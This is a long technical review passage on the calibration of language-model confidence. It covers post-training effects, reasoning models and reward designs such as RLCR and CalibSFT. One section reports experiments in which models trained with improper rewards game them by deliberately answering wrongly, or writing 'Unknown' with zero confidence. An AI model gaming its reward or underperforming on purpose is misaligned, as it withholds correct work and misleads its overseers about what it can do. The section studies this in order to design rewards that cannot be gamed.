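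Results from Mistral 7B may understate how much supervised tuning harms calibration. In the answer-label tests by Huang, Lu and colleagues, supervised tuning raised Mistral's ECE only slightly but multiplied Gemma 2 2B's by about six, so results from one model family can't establish how much each training stage contributes to miscalibration.

Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks, including reading questions, news classification, school mathematics and trivia. They used supervised fine-tuning for one copy, DPO for another and GRPO for the third, training each for 1,600 steps. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with a higher reward than the group's average.

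For tasks with fixed labels, they used the answer-label probability. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", a version of P(True). The averages over the seven tasks were:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
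| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but both lowered its ECE, and only DPO lowered its AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment couldn't test whether reinforcement learning makes a calibrated model miscalibrated. Supervised tuning removed most of the miscalibration, while more training for reward left most of it.

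The results for trivia questions without supporting documents show what the collapse looks like. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal-count bins by confidence. Six of the bins, from least to most confident, were:

| Bin | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: share correct | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 14% | 0.119 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.000 | 30% | 0.312 | 23% |
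| 5 | 0.011 | 44% | 0.457 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.959 | 67% | 0.644 | 64% |
| 7 | 1.000 | 79% | 0.784 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 96% | 0.938 | 98% |

The GRPO model was underconfident about its doubtful answers and overconfident about the others. The reward encourages this. Xie and colleagues also trained the copies to judge answers, and in GRPO a correct judgment earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The model therefore does best by always saying "No" when an answer has a 44% chance of being right and always saying "Yes" when the chance is 67%.

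In the starting model, confidence jumped from low to high too early, in answers that were right between 24% and 34% of the time. GRPO moved the jump to answers that were right close to 50% of the time. This probably explains why the ECE on these questions fell from 0.255 to 0.191. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to higher accuracy, but that can't be the reason here because accuracy stayed at 54%.

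Supervised tuning had an advantage in this test because log loss on "Yes" and "No" labels directly trains the measured signal to match how often answers are right. The test questions also came from the same tasks as the training data, and Xie and colleagues warn that the confidence may be unreliable elsewhere. Tuning can also reduce the model's accuracy. When they tuned the model on the reference solutions to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but when they used correct solutions the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

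Collapsed confidence is hard to use even when it separates right from wrong answers fairly well. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only if the model's confidence in its trivia answer is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because hardly any confidences fell between those values. After supervised tuning, the share ranged from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the tuned system looked up 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain that came from looking up all of them.

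Released models trained partly with reinforcement learning differ widely in calibration. Xie and colleagues tested five, whose average ECE ranged from 0.111 for GLM-4 9B to 0.256 for Gemma 3 4B. When choosing the best continuation of a scene, GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 0.016, about as low as many base models, while Gemma 3 4B had 0.357. GLM-4 did much worse when judging its own trivia answers, with an ECE of 0.315. Post-training can therefore leave at least one confidence signal well calibrated.

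### The dispute over reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them with correctness rewards, or on reasoning texts from a model trained that way. Researchers disagree about whether they are better calibrated. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that they are, while Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found them mostly overconfident. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that more reasoning makes confidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning breaks the calibration of sampled confidence in mathematics. The four studies compared different things:

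| Study | What it measured | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated confidence in ten levels | Reasoning models with ordinary tuned models |
| Mei and colleagues | Stated percentage | Four reasoning models on five question sets, and two of them at three levels of effort |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Agreement with experts' confidence labels | One model with different limits on its reasoning |
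| Nakkiran and colleagues | Sampled confidence | Direct answers with answers after reasoning |

### Stated confidence improves with reasoning

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary tuned versions from the same four families. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two on factual knowledge and four on subjects such as mathematics. Each model was told to work through the question, reflect on its confidence and then choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

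The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC together in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three, only the AUROC was worse. Some of the results on trivia were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |
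| EXAONE 3.5 Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these gains, since the accuracies are similar and EXAONE Deep was less accurate than its counterpart. The count of 33 is less certain because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures in all 16 columns of the main results. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the results for one of them are unknown.

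Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen to see which parts mattered. GPT-4.1 removed the hedging phrases, or the passages in which the model considered alternatives and went back on earlier steps. The model then gave its answer and confidence after reading the shortened text. On trivia, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%, the results were:

| Reasoning the model read | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
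|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without reflection on its confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives from the reasoning raised ECE the most, to slightly above its level with no reasoning. This left a one-sided argument for the final answer, which could easily make the model more confident. Removing hedging phrases made the model overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, because it mostly chose either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right.

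Ordinary tuned models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. For example, GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The gain therefore seems to come more from the reasoning text than from changes that reinforcement learning made to the weights. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. Both the reasoning models and the ordinary tuned models had already been through post-training, so reinforcement learning could still have harmed the calibration of the reasoning models' base models, even though the reasoning models did better in this comparison.

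*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) suggests why reasoning could help. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, works well because it uses extra computation to explore what the model might answer. A long chain of reasoning can do the same. If a model writes down two plausible candidates before answering, it can base its stated confidence on both instead of estimating its doubt without having seen the alternative.

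*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found that training on reasoning texts, and then reinforcement learning, each improved the calibration of stated confidence on tasks that need reasoning. But on tests of factual knowledge, reasoning models answered "I don't know" much less often. A reasoning model could therefore be better calibrated on the answers it gives and still attempt too many questions.

### More reasoning can reinforce a wrong answer

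Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on old tests that they had nearly mastered, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions chosen to be hard. The study included no ordinary models for comparison, so its results don't contradict the claim that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones.

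For each model, Mei and colleagues correlated accuracy with ECE across five question sets and four prompts. The correlation was about −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. An overconfident model that always stated the same confidence would have a correlation of exactly −1, so a correlation near −1 suggests that the model's stated confidence hardly changed when the questions got harder. Claude's changed more, and Mei and colleagues judged it the best calibrated of the four models.

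They then ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. According to the abstract, the models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average both accuracy and ECE improved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5% between low and high effort. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly rose, and ECE rose by much more. Deeper reasoning also made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

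The difference between the tasks makes sense because a model can work out many science answers from what it already knows, so reasoning gives it new grounds for confidence. If it doesn't know when an artist received a commission, reasoning can only produce arguments for a guess. In one example, a model reasoned from the biographies of Jasper Johns and Richard Serra that Johns commissioned a work in 1961, and stated 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969.

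When Mei and colleagues had a model look for flaws in this reasoning in a new session, the confidence fell to 20%. Across the harder question sets, neutrally asking models to reconsider their confidence slightly raised the average ECE, while asking them to find flaws lowered it. Asking for flaws improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident, so the method needs testing on each model.

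Yoon and colleagues found a similar result for length alone. They made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, but this did not necessarily improve calibration. The gain they found earlier came from reasoning that the models ended by themselves.

### Judging what experts believe

Lacombe and colleagues tested how well models judge experts' confidence in climate statements. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked models to restore them for 300 statements. A model that answers "high" where the experts wrote "medium" has misjudged the experts' confidence. This is not calibration in the usual sense, because the model's own confidence in its answer is unknown.

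Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash restored 41.7% of the labels. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a limit of 64 to 192 reasoning tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the early gain could be chance, but the fall from the peak is probably real.

The model's labels also became more overconfident with longer reasoning. On a scale from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", the overestimate grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with up to 384 tokens. On a second set, about how certain experts are that various substances cause cancer, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with up to 320 tokens. This resembles the SimpleQA result, since both tasks depend on facts that the model may not have learned and can't get by reasoning.

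Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints the labels next to the statements in its public reports, so the model may have found the answers there. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that longer reasoning always improves judgments of certainty, but it is weak evidence about the reliability of a model's confidence in its own answers.

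### Why sampled confidence can become too low

Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled confidence on mathematics problems and found that base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems in GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

Underconfidence can occur because wrong reasoning leads to many different answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times and gets 72 in 30 samples, while the other 20 contain slips at different steps and give a dozen different numbers. Its sampled confidence in 72 is 0.60. If the most common answer is right on 98 of 100 such problems, the model is underconfident by 38 percentage points.

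The same 0.60 would be nearly calibrated for a user who asks once, since about 60% of the samples are right. It is too low only for a system that takes the most common of 50 answers, because that answer is much more likely to be right.

On harder problems, the samples may share a mistaken approach and agree on a wrong answer, and collapse makes this more likely. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed one minus its accuracy, so the error must be small when the model is nearly always right. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error apart from this limit. Getting better at mathematics doesn't seem to be enough to make a tuned model's sampled confidence more reliable.

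Stated and sampled confidence can therefore move in opposite directions in the same reasoning model. For example, a model might give the same answer in 60% of its samples, state 95% confidence in each sample, and be right 98% of the time when the most common answer is chosen. Its stated confidence would be 35 points too high for a single answer but nearly right for the vote. Researchers who measured only single answers would reach a different conclusion about the model than those who measured only the vote.

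### What developers publish

OpenAI could compare GPT-4 before and after post-training because it had both versions and their token probabilities. Outside researchers usually can't get the pretrained version or the token probabilities of a closed model. Mei and colleagues used stated confidence partly for this reason, and they can't tell from their results whether the overconfidence they found came from pretraining, post-training or the request for a percentage.

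Six of the nine reports and model cards in which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results are for open models: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Anyone can measure the calibration of these models, and for several of them the developers have released a base version for comparison. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, only the developers can compare the base and post-trained models, as the GPT-4 report did. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe that report as an earlier exception that later releases did not follow. They consulted the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026, so their review doesn't cover newer models.

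## Training objectives that reward calibrated confidence

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it overconfident, because the reward does not depend on how confident the model was. Developers can use the same kind of training to reward calibrated confidence, but they have to choose the scoring rule carefully.

### Grading that makes guessing pay

Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it does best by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument, which applies to both tests and training, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

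Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. The instructions state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

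which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the average is 4p − 3:

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | Threshold of 0.75 | Best choice with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | "I don't know" |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

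Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence is above a given threshold and abstains otherwise. Such a model never has to state its confidence as a number. If it answers a question at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8, its confidence must be between the two.

### Why stating the true chance earns the most

The other approach is to have the model state a confidence and score that number. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence c. The Brier reward is −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong, so its expected value is

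−p × (1 − c)² − (1 − p) × c² = −(c − p)² − p × (1 − p).

A reward based on the Brier score gives the model −(c − y)², where c is its stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when c equals p, the probability that the answer is right. If p is 60%, the average reward is −0.24 when the model states 60%, −0.33 when it states 90% and −0.40 when it states 100%.

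If the reward subtracted the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference, the model would do best by claiming certainty about everything with more than a 50% chance of being right. The proportional scoring rule that Fang and colleagues tested has the same flaw.

### A loophole and its repair

The second term of the formula, −p × (1 − p), depends on which answer the model gives. It is zero if the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that is trained only on the Brier reward can therefore get the highest possible score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is much easier than solving the problem.

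Adding 1 point for a right answer closes the loophole. The expected reward becomes

p − (c − p)² − p × (1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

Stating the true chance is still best, and the best expected reward is now p², which rises with the chance of being right:

| Chance of being right | Best reward, Brier alone | Best reward, Brier plus correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
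| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The combined reward still favors attempting a question with a 10% chance of success, but the model also has to state 10% confidence, which lets the user or a program discard the answer.

### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 with this combined reward and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence.

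One training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested the models on similar questions and on six other question sets about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
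|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the ECE of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every answer. On the training task, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and removed almost all of the calibration error. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first model's answers, came close to RLCR on that task but takes much more compute to run.

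RLCR's stated confidence is only moderately calibrated and informative. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that always stated that accuracy as its confidence would score 0.24. Its ECE of 0.21 on the other question sets is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

Results on 15,000 mathematics problems were similar. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward. A short supervised stage before RLCR, using 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, lowered the ECE to 0.08 but also cut accuracy on the other question sets from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model forgot some of what it knew.

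Damani and colleagues then tested whether the written analysis or the reward improved calibration. On HotpotQA, leaving out the analysis raised RLCR's ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to train a model to give several answers at once, each with a confidence. For a patient with fever who is coughing up blood, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On a set of medical diagnoses, one response from this model found more of the plausible conditions than three separate attempts by the RLCR model, with less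 than half the text. But its first answer was correct for 43% of patients, compared with 55% for RLCR.

### Which rewards a model can game

RLCR is one of many possible combinations of correctness and confidence rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which of them are safe from deliberate wrong answers, which they call confidence reward hacking. They write a reward as two functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Deliberately wrong answers never pay, and stating the true chance is always a best choice, exactly when two conditions hold:

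- Matched slopes: at every c, f rises at a rate of (1 − c) × w(c) and g falls at a rate of c × w(c), where w(c) is the same in both and never negative.
- A fair start: as c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition makes the reward proper. If the chance of being right is p, raising c slightly adds p × (1 − c) × w(c) to the expected reward and subtracts (1 − p) × c × w(c), and these amounts are equal when c = p. The second condition rules out gaming. The gap between f and g never shrinks as c rises, so if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at c = 0, it does so at every confidence.

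RLCR meets the fair-start condition because a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0 at a stated confidence of 0. The Brier reward alone fails it because a right answer earns −1 there and a wrong one earns 0. RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty also fails, since a right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1. Its best expected reward is 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being right. This is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so a model earns more on those questions by deliberately answering wrongly with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0.

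To see whether models exploit this, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards. The table gives its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two random paragraphs removed, at three levels of difficulty, and on the easiest group in DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
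| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with a doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, as expected if it gives up mainly where it is likely to fail. Some of these models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Gaming did not always occur, and on another mathematics set the same reward left accuracy almost unchanged. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed completely. The formula does not predict so large a drop, because giving up lowers the expected reward on questions the model has more than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming occurs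 in practice.

The logarithmic score fails because its penalty has no limit, so a right answer with a stated confidence near 0 can lose far more than the 1 point it earns for correctness. The best expected reward is negative when the chance of being correct is below about 65%. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithmic part by 0.19, the reward became safe for confidences above 0.5%, and they saw no sign of gaming.

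### Rewards that lean one way

The function w(c) leaves developers some freedom. Every safe reward with w(c) above zero is highest when the model states its true chance, but the cost of missing it can differ between the two directions. Suppose the true chance is 60% and the model is off by 20 points. With four of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, the average loss compared with stating 60% is:

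| Reward | States 80% | States 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The hybrid gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so overstating confidence loses twice as much expected reward as understating it in this example. The best choice is 60% under each of the last three rewards, so a perfectly trained model would state 60% with any of them. Training leaves errors, though, and their direction is influenced by whether the reward penalizes overstating or understating more. Across most of the models and question sets, models trained with rewards that penalize understating more ended up more overconfident than those trained with the others.

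Strongly favouring caution can reduce accuracy. After training with the hybrid reward, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct had 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, although in theory the reward gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly. Tan and colleagues' conditions guarantee that the best possible model is accurate and calibrated, but not that training will find it.

### Averaging over thresholds

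Wu and colleagues first tried the threshold rule directly. They picked a random t for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They attribute this failure to the noise that the changing penalty adds to training.

In the second version, the model doesn't see the threshold t. It states a confidence c, and a program treats the response as an answer if c is at least t and as "I don't know" otherwise. The reward is averaged over all possible thresholds, so one response gives information about every threshold.

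Wu and colleagues keep the penalties finite by rescaling the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, where t is the confidence threshold. A model that states a confidence of 0.8 answers at the 80% of thresholds below 0.8. It abstains at the other 20%, where it receives between 0.6 and 1 point, an average of 0.8. Its reward is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 if the answer is right and −0.8 + 0.16 = −0.64 if it is wrong.

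These are the rewards that RLCR gives at a confidence of 0.8. When thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average always equals the RLCR reward. Giving more weight to some thresholds produces other rewards, and Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average of this kind, apart from a possible bonus for right answers. A developer can therefore choose w(c) based on how cautious the users will be. Putting more weight on high thresholds discourages overconfidence more strongly.

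Wu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year:

| Version | Accuracy, 2024 | Smooth ECE, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | Smooth ECE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.0% | 0.330 | 46.6% | 0.450 |
| Correctness reward | 70.5% | 0.223 | 60.8% | 0.301 |
| Average over even thresholds | 75.5% | 0.032 | 62.1% | 0.077 |
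| Value estimate | 70.2% | 0.070 | 62.7% | 0.042 |

The method in the last row needs no stated confidence. PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Wu and colleagues used, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will receive. When only right answers receive points, this prediction estimates the chance that the response is right. The critic worked about as well as stated confidence on mathematics but carried over less well to other subjects.

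On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, training on even thresholds lowered the smooth ECE from 0.821 to 0.459, compared with 0.665 for the critic. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. However, the threshold-trained model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly and must still have stated an average confidence of roughly 50%.

### Stated confidence clusters on a few values

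Even a safe reward can't teach a model to state confidence levels that it never tries, because reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only what appears in the model's own responses. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. They call a model's distribution of stated confidence before training the confidence prior.

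The habit persists because the size of each update to a number's score is proportional to how often the model already states that number. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of success on a group of questions, and it states 95% in 98 of 100 responses and 30% in the other two. The Brier reward averages −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%, so 30% is better. But the push towards 30% is only about one-thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model stated the two numbers equally often.

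When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly shifted probability between a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and check which are right.
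2. Give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3.
3. Train on equally many responses for each target value, because 61% of the original targets are exactly 0 or 1.
4. Teach the confidence from all responses, but the reasoning and answer only from correct ones.

The targets in the second step average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the question's real success rate. A model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones therefore still does best by stating 60%. The balancing in the third step changes this average, so the proof no longer applies, but Wang and colleagues found in experiments that calibration did not suffer.

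These are their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge:

| Version | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
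| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

The supervised stage, CalibSFT, also improved ECE and AUROC for four other methods that reward confidence. On the general tests, CalibSFT alone produced better confidence numbers but ranked answers worse, lowering AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. CalibSFT followed by RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.713.

### Using the model's confidence in its reasoning

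In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. The reward is RLCR's reward minus an extra penalty. For a right answer, the penalty grows with the squared difference between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it grows with the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose both penalties have a weight of 0.5 and the answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model then maximises its expected reward by stating about 54% for the answer and 32% for the reasoning. The reward favours underconfidence because the second penalty pushes the reasoning confidence down and the first ties the answer confidence to it. That may help a model that would otherwise be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but the size of the correction is unknown, and the reward does not give the model an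 incentive to state the true chance.

Lee and Lee compared their method with others on the same models, trained on mathematics and tested on six mathematics sets and six sets from other areas. In their comparison, behavioural calibration is a version of Wu and colleagues' method that combines confidences stated throughout the reasoning. For Qwen2.5 7B, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other areas | ECE, other areas | AUROC, other areas |
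|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Behavioural calibration | 54.8% | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

RL-ARC had the lowest ECE in both areas and lost less accuracy than the other two methods that reward confidence. But an AUROC of 0.54 is close to chance, so in unfamiliar areas these models mostly became less confident, and their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3 8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 after RL-ARC and 0.66 after RLCR.

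The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, RLCR scored 7.4 points lower on mathematics than correctness-only training, and RL-ARC scored 2.8 points lower. When Lee and Lee removed one penalty at a time, they found that the penalty on wrong answers produced nearly all of the improvement in ECE, while the penalty on right answers mainly helped accuracy.

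### Training without an answer key

All the methods so far need questions with checkable answers. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, use the model's own token probabilities instead. They start ten responses to each question from the ten most likely first tokens, let the model complete each one, and measure the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at every position in the final answer. The gap is 0.85 if those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, but only 0.05 if they are 0.4 and 0.35. They treat responses with larger average gaps as preferred and use ordinary preference training to teach the model to favor them.

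The method has an obvious risk, since it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. If a model is confidently wrong about a question, training will reinforce the mistake. The results, measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens rather than from stated confidence, are mixed:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 |
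| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 |

Accuracy rose in three of the four cases, which can lower ECE by itself. On ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy stayed the same, so calibration itself must have improved. These figures come from training with a separate reward model and PPO. When van Niekerk and colleagues instead trained directly on the comparisons with DPO, ECE on ARC Easy rose to 0.188.

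### Gains, costs and the size of the models

The ECEs in these studies are not directly comparable, because the question sets and the ways of calculating the error differ. The requirements and weaknesses of the methods are easier to set side by side:

| Method | Needed for training | Main weakness | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, or averaging over even thresholds | Checkable answers | Large errors remain on unfamiliar questions | 8 billion parameters |
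| Critic's value estimate | Checkable answers and a second network | Transfers less well to other subjects | 4 billion |
| CalibSFT before RLCR | Checkable answers and 50 responses to each question | More computation before the main training | 8 billion |
| RL-ARC | Checkable answers and two penalty weights to choose | The best stated confidence is below the true chance | 8 billion |
| Self-feedback | Ten responses to each question, no answer key | Can reinforce confident mistakes | 7 billion |

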